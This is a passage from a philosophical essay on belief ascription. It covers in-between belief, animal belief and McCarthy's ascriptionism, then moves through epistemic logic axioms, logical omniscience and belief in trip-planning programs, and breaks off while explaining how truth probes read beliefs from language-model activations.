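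These objections show that each simple answer leaves something out, but so does almost any short description of a person, so the omissions don't make the answers false. Schwitzgebel also argues, on practical grounds, that if we define belief as whatever we sincerely judge, people like Juliet can too easily think of themselves as free of racism. He accepts that his dispute with Zimmerman and Gendler is partly about terminology. His practical argument may be a good reason to use the word "belief" in his way, but we learn nothing more about Juliet from it.

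### The reply that Juliet has two beliefs

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that someone like Juliet believes both that the races are equal and that they are not. They are representationalists who think that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which need not agree. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel, because he had not put the three beliefs together. In the same way, one fragment, containing Juliet's egalitarian belief, would guide her speech and conscious planning, and another, containing her racist belief, would guide her less deliberate behaviour.

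If this is right, the vagueness is in our everyday descriptions, which allow only one answer where there are two, and what Juliet has stored need not be vague. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that representationalism will often clash with our intuitions about who believes what, but they think we should look to the science of belief instead.

They take a similar view of the person who is slowly forgetting an old neighbour's name. Her case seems borderline because we haven't said enough about it. If she can't recall the name but picks it out from a list, she still has it stored but has partly lost access to it. We would learn more from testing when she can recall or recognise the name than from our intuitions.

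Some of the vagueness may return, though. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that access to a stored representation comes in degrees. More or fewer mental systems can use it, more or less easily, and with more or less effect on behaviour. Suppose that a racist sentence stored in Juliet's mind affected only how close she stood to people at bus stops. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could insist that she believes it because she has stored it. But Schwitzgebel points out that the early visual system contains representations that nobody believes, so a representation has to be connected to the rest of the mind before it counts as a belief. The "room empty" record that appeared only on a display in the lobby raised the same problem. If a representation can be partly connected, representationalists have borderline cases too.

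### One stored belief or a patchwork of habits

An experimenter could still test whether Juliet has a stored racist belief, for example by seeing whether she uses it in new inferences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people saw sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When a 3 then flashed up too briefly for them to notice, they responded more readily to an 8, but a flashed 8 did not make them respond more readily to a 3. This suggests that people can draw an inference without being aware of it. Suppose Juliet hears of an unfamiliar board game that intelligent people tend to win. If she has a general racist belief, she should expect black players to lose, even though she has no habits connected with the game. If she has only habits to do with classrooms and job interviews, she has no reason to expect this.

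If one stored sentence causes her biased grading, her surprise in class and her low expectations of cashiers, removing it should weaken all three together, whereas separate habits could fade one at a time. Schwitzgebel mentions research by Ashby Plant and colleagues, who claimed that implicit prejudice against black people declined dramatically as people saw more of Barack Obama's presidential campaign. They used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair faces with positive and negative words. A change on that one test doesn't show whether grading and hiring would have changed too.

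Response times could also help distinguish stored beliefs from inferred ones. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict that people will confirm a stored belief, such as that there are eight planets, faster than one they have to infer, such as that there are fewer than 127 planets. They warn that speed alone proves little, since remembering an old password can take longer than working out whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush.

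Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also appeal to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then asked them to tell others that it was fun. People who received $1 for this later rated the task more highly than people who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while the people who received $1 had to persuade themselves that they hadn't lied. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that only beliefs with causes and effects of their own could produce such changes. But the people in the experiment gave up one attitude for another, so it doesn't show that anyone holds two contradictory beliefs for years.

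We could learn a lot about Juliet's mind from this kind of evidence without settling how to describe what she believes. Schwitzgebel could accept that she has two conflicting stored sentences and still say that she is in between, because for him belief is the overall pattern of dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would answer that if stored sentences explain the pattern, the word "belief" should refer to them. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that it is difficult to specify which representations cause the pattern. Juliet might have stored "black people are less intelligent", "black students are weaker at philosophy", or a hundred expectations about particular kinds of people. If experiments showed that one general sentence explained nearly all of her reactions, the representationalists' case would be much stronger than Schwitzgebel's. If experiments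 kept finding small, unconnected expectations, "she also believes the opposite" would be little more than a summary of her behaviour.

### The bone in the child's left hand

McCarthy would probably have thought that philosophers should spend less time on cases like Juliet's. His unpublished note *Ascriptionism* (1983) describes much of the philosophical search for the limits of mental concepts as "useless pedantry". His example is a young child who says of the family dog, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand."

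The child might have described what Fido saw or predicted what he would do next. According to McCarthy, she says Fido "thinks the bone is in my left hand" because this covers more of her experience than either. She may have forgotten how Fido got the idea and not know whether he will sniff, paw or bark, but her opinion about where he thinks the bone is can stay the same. Ascribing this belief to Fido also lets her explain his actions by his goals, as McCarthy did with the thermostat.

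She does all this without a definition of belief. McCarthy argues that we could easily make up situations in which she wouldn't know whether to say that Fido thinks something. Her answer might even depend on a recent event that she would later agree was irrelevant. So he doubts that there is any rule of the form "X believes Y if and only if…" for psychologists to discover. He recommends looking at how belief is related to wants and intentions in cases on which almost everyone agrees.

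McCarthy now also says that things have beliefs only in the sense that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to them, so he no longer separates legitimate ascriptions from useful ones. On this view the light switch has no beliefs, but whether something has a belief depends on what helps the people explaining it.

In *Animal Belief*, Fellows discusses a case in which a dog, Fido, rushes up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic on the lawn. The best explanation may be that Fido believed there was a bone there, but Fellows denies that Fido literally believed this. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, likewise says that the usefulness of ascribing thoughts to an animal doesn't by itself show that it thinks. McCarthy compares belief with momentum and entropy, which physicists ascribe to things to help make sense of what they observe. However, physicists agree on how to calculate momentum,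 whereas McCarthy thinks that two people probably don't have the same criteria for belief.

### What exactly Fido thinks

We know what Juliet's belief would be about, but it is hard to tell whether she has it. Something is clearly guiding Fido's behaviour, but it is hard to say exactly what he believes.

Davidson discussed a similar case from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog is chasing a neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog misses this, runs on to the oak, and rears up with its paws on the trunk. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson held that a creature can have a belief about trees only if it has many other beliefs about them. As Couto explains, these might include that trees have leaves, don't fly, and take up water through their roots. No particular belief is required, but without a general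 network of them we have no reason to say that a belief is about trees rather than something else.

Davidson made a related argument about the words we use to describe an animal's beliefs. Couto illustrates it with a dog whose owner is the President of the United States. When the owner gets home and the dog wags its tail, we say it believes that its owner is home. We could also explain the wagging by saying it believes that the President is home, or that the tallest man in the neighbourhood is home. According to Davidson, nothing a dog does could show which of these it has in mind, whereas a person could tell us.

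Philosophers usually take Davidson to have concluded that animals without language can't think. Couto argues that he meant only that we could never confirm that they do. If so, Fido might have a definite belief that we can't identify, which would be a matter of ignorance, not vagueness. *Davidson on Believers* is less favourable to Davidson's arguments. It claims it can show on empirical grounds that one premise or another is false on their most plausible consistent readings.

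Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, thinks there is a good case both for and against animals having beliefs. When a thirsty man goes to the refrigerator for a beer he saw his wife put there, we explain this by what he wants and believes. Dogs do similar things with food, and we have no other plausible explanation for their behaviour either. Since we are closely related to other animals, it would be remarkable if beliefs explained our behaviour but not theirs.

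Fido the dog knows almost nothing about bones. He has no idea where they come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear, and he couldn't tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in flavoured soy protein. If a person were this ignorant and couldn't learn more, we would hesitate to say that they had beliefs about bones.

The philosopher David Armstrong thought that animal psychologists might eventually discover the dog's own concepts. Stich supposes that they succeed in listing all the shapes, smells and textures that make Fido react as he does to bones. We still couldn't say "Fido believes that there is an object with these geometrical and chemical properties in front of him", because only someone who knew some geometry and chemistry could believe that. More research wouldn't help, because we describe beliefs with our own sentences, which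 fit only creatures that share many of our other beliefs. Davidson thought that these background beliefs had to be mostly true, whereas Stich thinks they have to be mostly like ours.

Stich then asks whether a state that functions like a belief can be one if no sentence expresses it. If it can, some beliefs are neither true nor false. If it can't, people from the distant past or future whose ideas were different enough from ours would have no beliefs. Whether something had beliefs would also depend on how much it resembled us, which Stich thinks is no basis for a science of behaviour. He concludes that our concept of belief doesn't settle the question, and quotes his young son's view of whether animals have beliefs: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

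Later writers have found his position hard to classify. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, list him with Davidson among those who argue that animals have no beliefs because they have no language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists him as a source of one of the main arguments that animals do think.

Stich is probably right that no English sentence fits Fido's state exactly, but some fit better than others. Suppose the child lets Fido see the bone in her left hand, closes both hands, and crosses her arms. If Fido follows the hand, "he thinks it's in that hand" is a better description than "he thinks it's on that side". If he goes to where the hand was, the second description is better. No such test would show whether he thinks of the thing as a bone, because he lacks most of what we know about bones. So part of what he believes could be fairly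 definite while the rest is not.

Researchers can therefore study animal beliefs without finding a perfect translation. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), Starzak and Newen proposed four testable criteria, the first of which is flexible use of information about the world. The university reports that chimpanzees, some dogs, scrub jays and crows have beliefs. A dog that had only learned to nose at the left side would do badly on the first criterion, while one that followed the hand, pawed at it, and gave up when it opened empty would do better.

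### Leaving the border alone or describing it

McCarthy's policy suits the child because she wants to know where Fido will look and doesn't need a theory of what bones are to him. There is also a good scientific argument for the policy. If people disagree about a case, or change their minds for irrelevant reasons, their answers are poor data for a theory of belief.

Setting borderline cases aside fails when somebody has to deal with one. A dean deciding whether Juliet should choose the new office manager by herself can't wait for a professor whose beliefs are clearer. Clear cases are also a poor guide to which signs of belief matter most, because in those cases all the signs appear together. When someone tells Schwitzgebel that John has replaced Georgia as department chair, he starts taking his questions to John, leaves his forms in John's box, and looks for John in the chair's office. His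 case doesn't help us decide how to describe someone who says that John is the chair but keeps going to Georgia.

McCarthy didn't always follow this policy himself. His most famous example, the thermostat, is far from a case on which almost everyone agrees. He might say he chose it for its simplicity, but Searle's reaction shows that a simple case can be as controversial as a complicated one.

Schwitzgebel's policy would help the dean more. A description of when Juliet is fair and when she isn't would give the dean reason to let her speak in the debate, hide students' names when she grades their essays, and have other people assess the applicants. Such descriptions are long, though, and we may not be able to predict what someone will do next from a list of what they have done so far. A complete record of Fido's sniffs and glances would be more accurate than "he thinks it's in my left hand",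 but much less useful to the child when she moves her hand.

Schwitzgebel's approach also works badly when people need a single answer for several purposes. Researchers who ask 2,000 people whether they believe in racial equality have to record Juliet as a yes or a no. Schwitzgebel allows a plain yes or no when the context makes clear what we want to know, but researchers may later use the same survey to predict both what people say in public and whom they hire.

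To describe the mixed pattern, we also need to know what an unmixed one would look like. We can say which of Juliet's reactions fit a belief in equality because we have a good idea of how a person who clearly believed in it would react. We have no such standard for Fido. His willingness to chew plastic counts against his having any beliefs about bones if we compare him with a human adult, but it may not if we compare him with other dogs.

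## A reservation program with exact axioms of belief

McCarthy wanted precise axioms of belief inside particular programs, while leaving the general idea of belief loose. He pointed out that a program that plans trips would have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers, and perhaps a passive form of knowledge to timetables. At the time, many people booked flights through agents, who sent requests to an airline's computer. A child can say what Fido thinks without a theory of belief, but the program needs rules because it has to do something definite when an agent reports a free seat and the airline's computer then rejects the booking.

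McCarthy uses an imaginary world to argue that the program couldn't avoid ascribing beliefs by simulating the airline's computer bit by bit. In John Conway's game of Life, each cell of an endless grid is on or off, and a simple rule fixes its next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Conway and Bill Gosper showed how to build computers out of such cells. McCarthy imagines robots built this way that know the rule and the exact starting state of their world. Their simulations still run slower than the world, so they never catch up with the present. No cleverer method could predict every configuration either, because a robot could use it to predict its own next move and then do something else. McCarthy claims, without a proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to other robots. A trip planner knows far less about an airline's computer than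 these robots know about each other.

### Belief in a model with two worlds

Most exact treatments of belief go back to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Hintikka used possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A person believes a sentence p, written Bp, if p is true in every world that fits what the person believes. Logicians draw an arrow from each world to the worlds that fit what the person believes there.

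Suppose flight 12 has just sold its last seat, but the trip planner is relying on an old message that one was left. The flight is full in w1, the actual world, and has a free seat in another world, w2. Let s be "Flight 12 has a free seat" and t be "Flight 12 can take another passenger", so both are false in w1 and true in w2. An arrow runs from w1 to w2, because w2 is the only world that fits what the planner believes. Another runs from w2 to itself, because the planner would believe the same thing if the seat were there. Every arrow from w1 leads to a world where s is true, so in w1 the planner wrongly believes that there is a free seat.

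The standard logic of belief has four axioms, called K, D, 4 and 5. The symbol → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | In w1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | If you believe "if p then q" and believe p, you believe q | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | "If s then t", s and t are all true in w2, so the program believes all three |
| D | If you believe p, you don't believe its opposite | Bp → ¬B¬p | The program believes s, and does not believe ¬s, which is false in w2 |
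| 4 | If you believe p, you believe that you believe it | Bp → BBp | The program believes s in w2, so in w1 it believes that it believes s |
| 5 | If you don't believe p, you believe that you don't | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | The program doesn't believe ¬s in w2, so in w1 it believes that it doesn't believe ¬s |

The last column checks particular sentences, but the pattern of arrows guarantees the axioms for all sentences. K holds for any pattern of arrows. D holds if every world has at least one arrow leaving it. Axiom 4 holds if, whenever arrows lead from x to y and from y to z, an arrow also leads from x to z. Axiom 5 holds if, whenever arrows lead from x to y and from x to z, an arrow also leads from y to z. Moving a single arrow can break these conditions. If the arrow from w2 ran to w1 instead of back to w2, the program in w1 would still believe that there was a free seat. In w2, however, it would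 believe that the flight was full, so in w1 it would believe that it believed the flight was full, and axioms 4 and 5 would both fail.

A logic of knowledge usually adds the axiom that whatever someone knows is true. The corresponding rule for belief, Bp → p, fails in w1, as it should, because the program is mistaken there. But the program also believes that if it believes there is a free seat, then there is one. Any believer that satisfies axiom 5 must believe Bp → p for every sentence p, so it cannot suspect a particular belief of being false while still holding it.

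### Where people and thermostats break the axioms

That is already stricter than ordinary belief, and the other axioms add to the strain. Keefe's author believes each of the 300 claims in her book and also believes that the book contains a mistake. By K, together with the assumption that she believes simple truths of logic, she must believe the single long sentence that joins all 300 claims with "and". By D, she can't then believe that this sentence is false. The logic therefore rules out a combination of beliefs that seems quite sensible. (Formalisms that use probabilities can allow it.)

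David Lewis's three beliefs about Nassau Street and the railroad cause more trouble because they contradict one another. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so under K he would believe every sentence. D avoids this by ruling out his holding all three beliefs. Neither result describes a man who had simply failed to put some facts about a town together. McCarthy's own conditions favor consistent beliefs but don't require them.

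Thermostats violate axioms 4 and 5. McCarthy wrote that his thermostat doesn't believe that it believes the room is too hot, but axiom 4 would require it to have that belief, a belief about that belief, and so on forever. It also has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, so axiom 5 would require it to believe that it has none. People fit these axioms better, but Juliet may not realise how little she expects of her black students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes axiom 5 as quite controversial and suited to the hyper-rational agents of computer science and game theory, who reason about their own information as fully as logic allows.

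A programmer who adds rules about knowledge to the trip planner can also make it unable to conclude that a travel agent is mistaken. Suppose the program applies axiom 5 to knowledge, so that people know when they don't know something. Suppose also that people believe whatever they know, and that when they believe something, they believe that they know it. If a travel agent doesn't know that flight 12 has a free seat, she knows that she doesn't know, so she believes that she doesn't know. By D, she then doesn't believe that she knows. So she doesn't believe there is a free seat, because if she did, she would believe that she knew it. The same reasoning applies to any sentence, so under these rules she believes only what she knows.

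According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kraus and Lehmann stated this result in 1986, and van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of the four assumptions avoids it. Each assumption sounds reasonable by itself, but a programmer has to drop one and can't tell which from the everyday use of "believe".

### Logical omniscience

The best-known problem arises from just K and the rule of necessitation, which lets us put B in front of anything we can prove in the logic. Suppose q follows logically from p.

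1. Since q follows from p, the logic can prove p → q.
2. By necessitation, it can also prove B(p → q).
3. By K, it can prove Bp → Bq.

So anyone who believes p believes everything that follows from it. They also believe every truth of logic. This is logical omniscience.

This result is absurd for a trip planner. If a customer wants to visit 30 cities as cheaply as possible, there are about 2.65 × 10³² orders in which to visit them, but the cheapest trip follows from the timetable and the fares. A program that believes the timetable and the fares would therefore already believe that this trip is the cheapest, and would have nothing left to work out. It could also expect an immediate answer from a travel agent who had read the same documents, because she would believe it too.

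Hintikka acknowledged that we can't infer that someone knows q just because they know p and q follows from it, since they may not see the connection. He first responded by changing how we describe such people. If q follows from what a travel agent knows, then it would be "indefensible" for her to deny q, even if she has never thought of it. Critics complained that this description attributes a limit in the person's reasoning to the sentence. In the 1970s he added impossible worlds, in which some laws of logic fail. The agent might unwittingly treat as possible a world where the timetable is correct but a different trip is cheapest, and then she wouldn't believe the right answer. But if anything can happen in an impossible world, hardly any rules of belief hold, so logicians have to restrict which impossible worlds to allow.

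Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's responses fail. He thinks that M. J. Cresswell's approach, a third option, can be repaired, but that it then becomes a theory in which the things people know are sentences. Defenders of possible worlds have often criticised such theories.

### What a program has stored and what follows from it

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguished explicit beliefs, which a system actively holds, from implicit beliefs, which are whatever would have to be true if the explicit ones were. Only implicit belief is logically omniscient. The planner has an implicit belief about which trip is cheapest before it calculates, and an explicit one afterwards.

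Levesque gave explicit belief its own exact rules by replacing complete worlds with situations. A situation can make a sentence true, false, both, or neither. A system explicitly believes a sentence if every situation that fits its explicit beliefs makes the sentence true. Suppose the planner explicitly believes "This ticket is refundable" and "Either this ticket is not refundable or changes are free". In ordinary logic, it follows that changes are free. But one of the planner's situations might make "This ticket is refundable" both true and false while leaving open whether changes are free. Both beliefs are true in that situation, but "Changes are free" is not, so the planner doesn't explicitly believe it. The planner does implicitly believe it, because implicit belief excludes incoherent situations, and changes are free in every coherent world that remains.

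One of Levesque's aims for this weaker logic was faster computation. If the sentences are in a suitable standard form, a computer can quickly check whether one explicit belief implies another, whereas checking ordinary logical consequence can take impractically long. The logic still has the odd result that anyone who explicitly believes that flight 12 leaves at nine also explicitly believes that it leaves at nine or that Napoleon won at Waterloo. It is also hard to see why a planner that just hasn't yet drawn a conclusion should count as entertaining a contradictory situation.

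Levesque's first version also left out beliefs about beliefs, which a trip planner needs in order to work out whether the agent thinks the customer has paid. Fagin and Halpern extended it to several believers and to beliefs about beliefs in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985). They also proposed a logic in which someone must be aware of a concept before they can have explicit beliefs about it. An agent who has never heard of a small airport has no explicit beliefs about flights from it, even if her timetable implies that there are some.

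Representationalists count a belief as implicit only if the believer could derive it quickly, whereas Levesque's implicit beliefs include everything that follows from the explicit ones, however long the derivation. A programmer could set a limit between the two, such as whatever the planner can derive in ten steps or two seconds. Any such limit would be exact but a little arbitrary, like a cut-off for "tall" at 178 cm.

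### A sentence that the program cannot consistently believe or not believe

Hintikka's B is an operator, which attaches to a sentence to make a longer one, as "not" does. McCarthy's B(s,p) is a predicate, which relates a state to a named sentence just as "is taller than" relates two people. *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics* (Laan, 2025) discusses both approaches. Predicates are attractive for a trip planner because they make it easy to state general rules. The rule "The agent believes everything on her screen" becomes "For every sentence x, if x is on her screen, she believes x". The basic operator language can't express this rule because it can't refer to sentences.

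However, a language that can refer to its own sentences and describe how they are built can usually produce a sentence about itself. Let d be "The planner does not believe d", and suppose the planner's beliefs obey the four axioms and necessitation.

If the planner believes d, then by K it believes that it doesn't believe d, because d is equivalent to "the planner doesn't believe d". By 4, it also believes that it does believe d. D rules out believing both, so the planner can't believe d. But then by 5 it believes that it doesn't believe d, which is equivalent to d, so it does believe d, and the rules are contradictory.

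Richard Montague proved in 1963 that treating necessity or idealised knowledge as a predicate of sentences leads to inconsistency, and Richmond Thomason proved a similar result for idealised belief in 1980. In *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001), Cross argues that Thomason's assumptions imply that an ideal believer with consistent beliefs can't believe even Robinson's arithmetic, a weak theory of whole numbers. Cross claimed that a related result holds for believers who aren't ideal in any way, though he later corrected several lemmas and a theorem.

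These results led many researchers to prefer operators. But Perlis showed in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that operators are no safer when given the same power of self-reference. The usual operator languages avoid the paradox because they can't express d. Laan thinks philosophers have been wrong to neglect the predicate approach, and gives a theorem about when its paradoxes arise.

McCarthy's remedy was to express the beliefs in a language without the paradoxical sentences, since whoever ascribes beliefs chooses the language for them. A travel agency would lose little by this. If a prankster sent the planner the message "You do not believe this sentence", the planner could record the message's arrival without treating its content as something to believe. This wouldn't satisfy a logician who wants a general theory of belief, because people can understand the message and wonder whether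 they believe it.

### A list of beliefs in a working program

Many working programs store their beliefs much more simply. Belief-desire-intention programs, which draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning, keep a list of beliefs, a set of goals, and the plans they are currently committed to. Their programmers also write a library of plans, each with a trigger and a list of beliefs the program must have before it can use the plan.

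For example, a customer's request to be in Boston by noon might trigger a booking plan that requires the belief "Flight 12 has a free seat". If that entry is on the list, the program adopts the plan as an intention and sends the airline a request. If the airline replies that the flight is full, the program deletes the entry, abandons the plan and looks for another one. The program won't draw even an obvious conclusion unless somebody has written a rule that leads from one entry to another, so K can easily fail. Something like axiom 5 is easier to achieve, because the program can search the list and find that an entry is missing.

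In 1991 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff nevertheless published a logic for such agents in which beliefs obey the axioms K, D, 4 and 5. Theorists can use the logic to prove what an ideal agent would do, but the program itself runs on the list. Asked how many beliefs the program has, the programmer might say 4,000 and the theorist infinitely many. Both can be right if the programmer is counting explicit beliefs and the theorist implicit ones.

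### How exact rules fit a loose concept

McCarthy describes the published axiomatisations of belief as partial second-order definitions. Like his own seven conditions, they test a whole belief predicate rather than identify which states of an airline's computer are beliefs. For instance, they rule out a predicate that ascribes to the computer both a belief that flight 12 is full and a belief that it isn't.

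The word "partial" matters because a predicate can pass this test and still be useless. Suppose we say that a stone believes every true sentence and no others. Its beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them. When it believes a sentence, it also believes that it does, and when it doesn't, it believes that it doesn't, because these are true sentences too. The stone therefore satisfies all four axioms, while the thermostat and Lewis do not. We need the rest of McCarthy's conditions, such as economy, to exclude the stone. The axioms are best seen as a standard that a programmer adopts for certain believers and purposes, using the looser conditions to help decide when to adopt it.

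McCarthy also explains how a concept can be exact in one theory and have no exact meaning outside it. Let T be a detailed theory of the airline's computer, with a state s that covers every bit of memory and every message on its way. Let T′ be the planner's theory, with a state s′ that covers only what the computer believes about each flight and what it is trying to do. The formula atp(s,T′) means that T′ is applicable when the world is in state s, and corr(s,s′) means that s′ corresponds to s. McCarthy requires that:

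for every s, if atp(s,T′), then there is some s′ such that corr(s,s′);

for every s and s′, if corr(s,s′), then f(s) = f′(s′).

Here f could be the computer's reply to a booking request, worked out from its detailed state, and f′ the reply worked out from the planner's simplified state. Millions of detailed states might correspond to the single simplified state in which the computer believes that flight 12 has one free seat. The planner can ignore the differences between those detailed states as long as the two replies match.

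T′ can also contain functions with no counterpart in T. For example, a function might give the reply the computer would have sent if it had believed the flight was full. We can change that belief in T′ and leave everything else alone, but in T the memory could have been different in countless ways, and nothing singles out one of them. McCarthy gives the example of two ski instructors watching a pupil fall. One says the pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and the other blames him for not putting his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that the first was right. They can settle this without imagining a whole alternative world because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight vary separately.

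On this account, people can agree on the answers to questions inside a theory while disagreeing about whether the theory is justified. Searle could agree that in T′ the computer believed at 9.04 that flight 12 was full, and still deny that it believes anything. Some vagueness also remains in atp. If the computer crashes after taking a payment but before reducing the number of free seats, it isn't clear whether T′ still applies. McCarthy doesn't give a general rule for this, and a precise one would probably have to differ for each machine.

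### Mount Everest and approximate predicates

McCarthy, in *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories*, returned to the subject in 2000. He calls a predicate approximate if it has no complete definition of the form "if and only if". We may still know a sufficient condition for it, suff, and a necessary condition, nec:

for every x, if suff(x), then p(x);

for every x, if p(x), then nec(x).

A case that meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one is undecided. For a machine to believe that a flight has a free seat, it might be sufficient that the machine stores a record of the free seat, uses the record in every relevant decision, and reports it when asked. It might be necessary that the machine has some state that depends on information about seats and affects what it does. Similar conditions for believing "The room is too cold" would leave the thermostat's case undecided,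 since it has the right sort of state but can't report anything.

The two conditions may coincide for a restricted class of things. McCarthy's example is a grocery where an object is a lemon if and only if it is a small yellow fruit. This definition works because the shop sells no other small yellow fruit, though it would be a terrible one for a botanist. Similarly, if every computer on an airline's network runs the same booking software, any computer that has the necessary sort of record may also use and report that record in all the right ways. The planner can then use an exact rule for that network, but it shouldn't apply the rule to travel agents, who sometimes misread their screens.

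A sentence can also be definitely true even if one of its terms is ill-defined. People definitely climbed Mount Everest in 1953, although nobody can say exactly which rocks and ice belong to the mountain. McCarthy rejects the idea that there is an unknown truth about whether each rock belongs to it. If there were, people who drew the boundary differently in future would be arguing about who was closer to the truth, and he thinks such an argument would be fruitless. Williamson, by contrast, holds that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't know. McCarthy contrasts the rocks with the question of whether George Mallory and Andrew Irvine reached the summit in 1924, which has an answer that someone may discover.

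The Everest example supports exact reasoning about belief in clear cases. A planner can conclude that an agent believes flight 12 is full without settling where belief begins. But every reasonable boundary of Everest includes the summit, while there is no such agreement that an airline's computer has beliefs. Searle would deny that any such machine does. The argument therefore lets us set aside disputes about borderline cases, but not the dispute about whether these machines have beliefs at all.

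McCarthy distinguishes concepts that we refine by learning more from those that we refine by defining more. A child who can barely tell lemons from other yellow fruit can learn more about them, because lemons are a real species. Courts and legislators refine "taxable income" by making further decisions, and there is no true notion of it for economists to discover. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat belief rather like lemons, since they expect science to show what it is. Schwitzgebel's practical argument about Juliet treats it more like taxable income. For McCarthy (1999), an intrinsically approximate concept is one that neither nature nor human convention fully defines. He lists "X believes P" among his approximate concepts, because both what counts as believing and what exactly is believed are approximate, and he expects this to be true of robots too.

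### Programs that notice an ambiguity only when it matters

A program with exact rules will sooner or later meet a case they don't fit. McCarthy's draft *Vagueness for the practical man* (1981) describes what it should do then. His example is a law against attempting to bribe a public official. It is unclear whether someone has broken this law if he didn't know the person he was bribing was an official, or wrongly thought he was one. It is also unclear whether someone has broken it if he lets it be known that he will pay $5,000 to any official who can fix his drunk-driving conviction, and no official can. People use the idea of attempted bribery for years without noticing these puzzles. Some people notice them, fail to solve them, and go back to using the idea as before.

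McCarthy wanted programs to have the same ability. When a program met a puzzle, it could choose one meaning, split the concept into several, or give up on that case and keep using the concept elsewhere. He hoped to do this with non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program draws a conclusion but withdraws it if new information reveals an exception. The trip planner might assume that an agent believes what is on her screen unless something prevents this. If new information shows that she is looking at yesterday's screen, the planner withdraws its conclusion about her but keeps the rule for other agents.

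The draft doesn't contain a worked-out system, and McCarthy admitted in it that he was having difficulty writing the paper. Nearly twenty years later he still hadn't classified the ways in which concepts are approximate. Researchers have since tried to formalise approximate objects and predicates in logic, starting from a simple account of what exists, but their first results were preliminary.

### Whether exact axioms change the subject

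Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. Zoologists, for example, replaced an everyday idea of fish that included whales with a narrower one that supports more generalisations. Carnap thought a good replacement should be similar enough to the old concept, exact, fruitful, and as simple as these aims allow.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this changes the subject. If someone is puzzled by an ordinary concept, giving them a different one doesn't remove the puzzle. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to a man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. If someone asks whether a travel agent believes a certain trip is the cheapest, and is told that she does because it follows from her timetable, they have good reason to make the same objection.

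Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is handy for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses an instrument made for cutting them, a microtome, and nobody accuses her of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife. This is a good defence of the trip planner's programmer, who wants to book flights and isn't puzzled about belief. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the airline's computer believes anything, since the four axioms only specify what its beliefs must be like if it has any.

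Not every exact concept of belief is suitable for booking flights, either. A planner whose axioms imply that agents believe every consequence of their timetables will waste time waiting for answers the agents can't give. The programmer can discover this by watching what happens at the agency, and replace the axioms with Levesque's or with a list. But to recognise the mistake, the programmer must already be able to tell that the agent doesn't believe the trip is the cheapest, and this relies on the ordinary concept of belief. McCarthy allows such corrections, because he counts a belief predicate as good only if it agrees with our ideas of what the believer would believe.

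## A language model's belief that Oslo is in Norway

A chatbot will usually answer "Norway" when someone asks which country Oslo is in, but its language model has no list of beliefs in which a programmer could find the line "Oslo is in Norway". A booking program does have such a list, so a programmer can read it to find out whether the program believes that flight 12 has a free seat.

A language model takes a piece of text and calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It turns each token in the text into a long row of numbers, called activations, and revises these numbers in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, a token's activations can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. The model bases its prediction on the last token's final activations. After "Oslo is in", a good model gives "Norway" a high probability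 and "banana" a very low one.

Murray Shanahan and others have argued that a language model doesn't really know or believe anything, because all it does is predict which words come next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selects for reproduction, not true belief, yet people came to track the truth about many things. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text, though whether any model does so is an empirical question.

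The usual ways of measuring belief don't help much with a language model. We can offer a person a bet on whether a restaurant is open, but a model can't collect its winnings, and it's unclear whether it would care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the model instead, because researchers can read every number in it, change any of them, and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

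### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads information, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. To train one, researchers collect statements they can confidently label true or false, such as "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Peru". They feed each statement to the model and record the activations at the last word in one layer. They use the last word because the activations at "Oslo" can't reflect whether the sentence ends in "Norway" or "Peru". The probe receives only these activations and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe until its output is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The researchers then test it on statements they did not use in training.

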